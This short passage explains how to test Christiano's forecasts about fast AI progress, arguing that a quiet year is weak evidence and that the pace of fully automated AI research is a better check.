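Christiano's one-year forecast can be checked in September 2027, but a year without the event he forecasts would be only weak evidence against it. Someone who had trusted his 4% and a rival's 0.1% equally would then favour the rival by only 51 to 49. His one-in-three forecast is bolder, but it applies only if nobody slows down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed some of their training by the time he made it. A more useful test is his view that, in the six months after AI becomes able to do all AI research by itself, algorithms could improve more than they have since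 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. If AI research is fully automated and progress continues at roughly its old pace, he will have a good reason to lower his estimate.
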